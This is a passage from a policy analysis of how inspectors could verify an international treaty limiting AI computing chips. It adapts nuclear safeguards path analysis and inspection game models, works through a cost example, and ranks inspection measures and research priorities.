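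*Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Allen, Dreicer and colleagues, 2015) describes a workshop that tried a systems approach on an imaginary treaty limiting two nuclear powers to 500 deployed warheads each. In one path, a state reached 660 by loading declared reserve warheads onto declared reserve aircraft, without hiding anything. Allen and colleagues expect checks on declared items to be fairly traditional accounting, but say that proving no undeclared items exist could be onerous. They suggest concentrating first on the point where an undeclared warhead would have to meet a delivery system. Hidden AI chips have no such point, because a hidden cluster can train a model without using a declared site.

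Critics of path analysis mostly object to its reliance on judgement. Bytchkov and Cooley point out that the team evaluating each country estimates what that country could do and how long it would take, so the results may lack objectivity and transparency. The resulting inspection plans are internal, and nobody outside the IAEA has assessed how well they work. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) reviewed proposed methods and past cases and found that estimates of completion times can be very uncertain and open to bias. They also call replacing human judgement with algorithms "contentious".

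The IAEA has since tried to make the work more consistent. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec et al., 2026) describes a software tool that applies standard coverage goals to each path and calculates the minimum frequency and intensity of inspections needed to meet them. This should reduce differences between teams, but someone still has to estimate what a state can do.

### Adding the cheater's response

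A ranked list of paths does not show how a state would react to the inspection plan. Listner, Canty and colleagues, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, add this by treating inspection as a game between a state and an inspectorate. Their model needs several inputs:

- a map of the steps by which the state could reach weapons material
- a grade from 0 (very attractive) to 3 (very unattractive) for each step's technical difficulty, time and cost
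- the cost of each inspection objective, and the chance that a step goes undetected when inspectors pursue it
- the value each side places on successful cheating, detected cheating, false alarms and honest compliance

The model averages the three grades for each step and adds up the averages along a path. The path with the lowest total, *l*₁, is the most attractive and has a value of 1. Any other path *i* has the value *l*₁ ÷ *l*ᵢ. If *d* is the value of a path, *β* the chance that the whole path goes undetected and *b* the cost of being caught, the state's expected payoff from cheating is:

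*dβ* − *b*(1 − *β*)

The model finds *β* by multiplying the chances for the separate steps, as in the earlier example of dummies combined with a hidden cluster.

A program then searches for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. By repeating the calculation with different budgets, inspectors can find the cheapest plan that makes compliance the state's best choice. *A strategic model for state compliance verification* (Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2016) extended the approach to arms control treaties in general and tried it on a case study with prototype software.

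The formula for a path's value would need to change for AI. Every nuclear path in the model ends in weapons-usable material, so it is reasonable to rank the paths by how easy they are. Different ways of cheating with AI chips can yield very different amounts of computing power, so an easy path to 100 chips may be worth less than a hard path to 100,000.

A more serious problem is that nobody has a good way to estimate the chance of finding an undeclared site. Listner and colleagues call this an unsolved task and suggest four starting points. The simplest assumes that a full set of measures would detect 90% of secret activity because it detects that much at declared sites, but they admit this assumption would be almost impossible to validate. The others use Bayes' theorem, counts of past cases, or an error estimate for each stage of intelligence analysis. Counting past cases would not help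 with an AI treaty because there are none.

Declared sites are much easier for researchers to study. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization* (2016) calculates detection chances by simulating violations at one uranium enrichment plant. For secret sites, Arno writes in *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* (2022) that the IAEA's targets would probably specify how often staff carry out certain analyses and visits. Such targets measure effort, so inspectors could meet all of them without finding anything.

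Listner and colleagues still want numbers, because without them inspectors cannot justify moving money from measures whose effect they can calculate to a search whose effect they cannot. This is a good reason to use rough estimates, provided inspectors test how much their plan changes if the estimates are wrong.

### A two-route example

Suppose a state can either run a hidden cluster, which is worth 10 to it, or swap declared chips, which is worth 6. If caught, it loses the gain and suffers a penalty of 20. Inspectors spend a share *x* of their budget searching for hidden compute and the rest checking declared chips. They detect hiding with probability 0.6*x* and swapping with probability 0.9(1 − *x*). The numbers are invented, but 0.6 is lower than 0.9 because hidden sites are harder to find.

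The state's expected payoffs are:

- hiding: 10(1 − 0.6*x*) − 20(0.6*x*) = 10 − 18*x*
- substitution: 6 − 26 × 0.9(1 − *x*) = 6 − 23.4(1 − *x*)

Hiding loses money when *x*, the share of the budget spent looking for hidden chips, is above 10 ÷ 18, or 56%. Substitution loses money when 1 − *x* is above 6 ÷ 23.4, or 26%, so *x* must be below 74%. The inspectors therefore deter both only if *x* is between 56% and 74%.

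| Share spent on the search | Payoff from hiding | Payoff from substitution | State's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +10 | −17.4 | Hide |
| 50% | +1 | −5.7 | Hide |
| 66% | −1.9 | −2.0 | Comply |
| 80% | −4.4 | +1.3 | Substitute |
| 100% | −8 | +6 | Substitute |

More than half the budget here should go to looking for hidden chips, because hiding chips is worth more to the state than swapping them and is harder to detect. But if the search gets the whole budget, the state can swap declared chips at no risk and gain the full 6. An even split also fails, because the state still gains slightly from hiding chips.

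The safe range is sensitive to the assumptions. Deterring both routes takes 81% of the budget, so a cut of more than 19% would leave no split that works. The range also disappears if a fully funded search would find fewer than about 45% of hidden clusters, instead of the assumed 60%. Since nobody knows the true figure, inspectors could not be sure that a safe range existed. Doubling the penalty for being caught to 40 widens the range to between 33% and 86%, while halving the penalty to 10 eliminates it.

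A state that combines dummies with a hidden cluster faces both kinds of check. If inspectors spent 66% of their budget on the search, they would have a 58% chance of detecting the dummies, the cluster, or both. If the combined scheme were also worth 10, the state's expected payoff would be −7.4, much worse than from either method alone.

Some measures work against both swapping declared chips and hiding undeclared compute. Suppose an informant programme costs a tenth of the budget and gives an independent 10% chance of exposing any violation. Deterring both routes would then take about 69% of the budget, including the programme, instead of 81% without it. This is a strong reason to fund such measures before deciding how to split the rest.

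The example also assumes that twice the money brings twice the detection, which is not true of random chip checks. In the earlier case of 1% bad chips and a perfect test, a second batch of 300 checks would add less than five percentage points to the 95% chance from the first. For searches, doubling the money may more than double detection if a small team finds almost nothing. Suppose a full team finds 60% of hidden sites in a region and half a team finds only 10%. If inspectors have one team for two regions, sending the whole team to a region chosen at random gives each hidden site a 30% chance of being found, compared with 10% if they split the team.

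Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms‐control inspection effort*, study an inspector dividing effort between two parties. They recommend spreading effort across both when extra resources bring diminishing returns, and concentrating it on one, chosen at random, when returns increase. They also find that fixed rules for allocating inspections can be very inefficient. An AI treaty body would face the same problem when dividing its staff between countries. Avenhaus and Canty (2011) also treat this problem as a game in *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources*. Governments may still insist on fixed quotas because they look fair.

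### Where researchers would put the effort

Most proposals for AI treaties focus more on chips that inspectors already know about than on hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and list 15 kinds of measure for keeping monitored chips within the rules, 11 for controlling new chips and 8 for finding hidden ones. These counts are a rough guide to emphasis, since one good measure may be worth several weak ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden capacity decides whether verification succeeds.

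But they do not conclude that research should concentrate on it, because progress there may be harder. The other two parts also have a last resort, since a treaty body can shut down a monitored site or halt production at the few factories that make the chips.

Baker and colleagues want states to build several largely independent layers of verification, so that one can fail without the others failing too. The three layers that rely on people are the most ready to use, and they can reveal both hidden sites and false reports from declared ones. However, nobody knows how well they would work if staff were loyal.

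The main arguments for on-chip mechanisms are that they could be more precise and less intrusive. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margins of error, because they show most clearly what a chip has done. Koopmanschap and Barten add that licences built into firmware would reduce the need for on-site inspectors, and that automatic checks could make an agreement more acceptable by letting permitted work continue. These benefits depend on solving the security problems described earlier.

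Cankaya would rather monitor declared sites with external equipment than rely on chips that both sides trust. The design deliberately leaves out chip tracking, and a reader objected that it would fail if governments and companies could build data centres unknown to the inspectors. Cankaya agreed that tracking was very important but said that it was an earlier problem and more political than technical. Even if the equipment works at declared sites, a treaty body could buy the whole system and still have no protection against an undeclared cluster.

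Better checks can also create new objections, and a check that looks efficient on paper is worth little if a state refuses to allow it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that each added measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, and that protecting that information leaves some uncertainty. By this standard, a check that a registered chip is present and working is fairly easy to accept, since it need not reveal what the chip was computing. Network taps and visits to undeclared military buildings would be harder to negotiate.

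These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different chips and different periods. On-chip features could help with chips made several years from now, external devices with chips already in declared data centres, and searches with chips that were never declared. There is little reason to delay inspections in the first years of a treaty until better chips are available. The disagreement about research is harder to resolve, and depends on whether better-funded research could make small hidden sites much easier to find.

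### Chip accounts depend on chip identities

Even a perfect chip register would be useless if a state could copy the identities in it. Suppose a data centre declares 1,000 chips, and the operator moves 100 of them to a hidden site and replaces them with dummies that have the same serial numbers. An inspector who reads the labels will count 1,000 chips with serial numbers that match the register. The register would then make matters worse by giving inspectors false confidence that no chips had gone missing.

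Inspectors therefore have to check for copied identities when they account for chips, which means switching on a sample of the chips as well as reading their labels.

Working replicas are harder to detect, because they would pass a power-on test and might hold a copy of the original's secret key. Inspectors would normally notice the duplicate identity if both chips answered a challenge, but the original in the hidden cluster never receives one, so they would see only the replica. They might discover the duplication if they later raided the hidden site and compared its chips with the register. A measured fingerprint could reveal the swap sooner, if the method proves reliable.

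Chip checks also depend on good accounts. An inspector can challenge a chip only if it is on the register, and even if every declared chip passes attestation, inspectors learn nothing about chips the state left out. Good accounts also make the search easier by limiting how many chips a state could hide. In the two-route example, suppose better accounts reduced the number of chips available for a hidden cluster, so that hiding was worth 8 instead of 10. Inspectors would then need to spend only 48% of their budget on the search to deter hiding, down from 56%.

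A strict division between checking chips and searching for hidden ones can mislead a budget planner, because money spent on checking chip identities protects the declared site and also helps cut off a hidden site's supply. Similarly, the IAEA kept nuclear material accounting, and its verification in the field, at the core of safeguards even after it widened its work to look for undeclared activity.

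### What to pay for first

A treaty body with limited money should start with measures that cover several ways of cheating and work on existing chips. The table ranks six measures for the first years of a treaty. Its staffing and cost figures are rough assumptions for a world with 10 million advanced chips, with each staff member costing $300,000 a year.

| Rank and measure | What it addresses | Basis | Cost per year |
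|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare sales records with a first inventory | Old stock, diversion | 100 staff | $30m |
| 2. Informant programme and interviews | All routes | 50 staff | $15m, plus rewards |
| 3. Random identity and power-on checks | Dummies, some replicas, diversion | 232,000 checks at $430 | $100m |
| 4. Monitor chip factories and memory supply | Secret output, replicas | 10 inspectors at each of 20 factories | $60m |
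| 5. Visit large data centres and suspicious buildings | Undeclared clusters | 1,325 visits by four people for a week | $32m |
| 6. Make all declared chips tamper-proof | Modified chips | 1% of the price of 10 million chips | $3.5bn, once |

Together, the first five measures would cost about $240 million a year and employ roughly 700 people, two and a half times the number of inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. For comparison, the Trump administration requested $450 million for the US export enforcement agency for fiscal year 2027, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. The ranking is more reliable than the cost estimates. Sales records come first because they are most useful before chips have time to disappear. Visits come fifth only because inspectors need records and tips to choose the right buildings, but visits should still start in the first year.

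Cheap identity checks rank well above tamper-proofing because inspectors only need to check a sample of chips. A check costs about $430, including the visit, and the plan needs it for only 2.3% of chips. Tamper-proofing costs slightly less per chip in the table, but it has to cover every chip that inspectors want to rely on. The 1% figure is optimistic, because it is the ambitious end of what Cankaya hopes external monitoring equipment will cost. A treaty that does not yet rely on chips' own reports can postpone most of the expense of tamper-proofing. Seals that show tampering would be a sensible compromise for the most sensitive sites.

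The inspectors' budget leaves out a larger cost to operators. Each check would cost them $4,800 in lost computing, as calculated earlier, so 232,000 checks would cost $1.1 billion, or about 0.6% of what 10 million chips could earn in a year. Operators would probably tolerate this cost, but they would have good reason to press for faster tests.

Remote checks could reduce the number of site visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using chips' response times as a first check on their location, then sending inspectors or asking for video when something looks wrong. This approach is relatively cheap because it uses attestation features that some chips already have. But it reveals little about chips in transit or in warehouses, so stored chips would still need physical checks.

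The same report proposes accrediting private auditors to make up for a small public budget. That could help a treaty body grow quickly, but given the allegation about a "friendly" auditor in the Supermicro case, the body would need to choose the auditors itself and sometimes repeat their checks.

Once these basic measures are in place, inspectors should add more chip checks only while each batch noticeably improves the chance of detection. After that, money is usually better spent searching for undeclared clusters. Inspectors should keep the exact sites and dates of inspections secret and move staff between tasks unpredictably, so that a state cannot wait for attention to shift elsewhere. They should keep checking some chips even after years without a violation, because the checks may be why nobody has tried swapping them.

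### Spending on research

Research priorities need a separate ranking, because the weakest part of an inspection system is not always the part that research can improve most. Suppose $10 million of research could raise the share of modified chips that a test recognises from 10% to 50%. If 1% of chips were modified, the chance of finding one in 300 checks would rise from 26% to 78%. If the same money would raise the yearly chance of finding a hidden cluster from 25% to only 27%, the chip test would be the better investment, even if hidden clusters were the greater danger.

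Nobody knows which of these gains is realistic, so the best early projects are cheap tests to find out. Researchers could start by testing satellite detection on sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, the range missing from the existing test, and deliberately hide some of the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten want to know whether new or combined methods can find smaller clusters, or whether no method would work below a certain size. If such a limit exists, further spending on the search would be wasted, and negotiators would need to rely more on controlling chips.

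Research on identifying individual chips should come next, starting with a blind trial of whether fingerprints can tell apart thousands of chips of the same model. This research would cost little compared with new hardware and could strengthen both the chip accounts and the inspections that depend on them. Independent teams should also try to defeat network taps and power sensors before any state relies on them. Baker and colleagues recommend such adversarial testing, along with voluntary pilot programmes for companies before a treaty exists.

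Fully tamper-proof chips and server enclosures are a longer-term investment. Baker and colleagues list both as unsolved problems, and a new chip design helps only after manufacturers have adopted it and replaced much of the old stock. That is a reason to begin the research early, but not to fund it with money from the first inventory. Inspectors who miss old stock at the start may never get another good chance to find it, while a late chip design can still go into the next generation of hardware.
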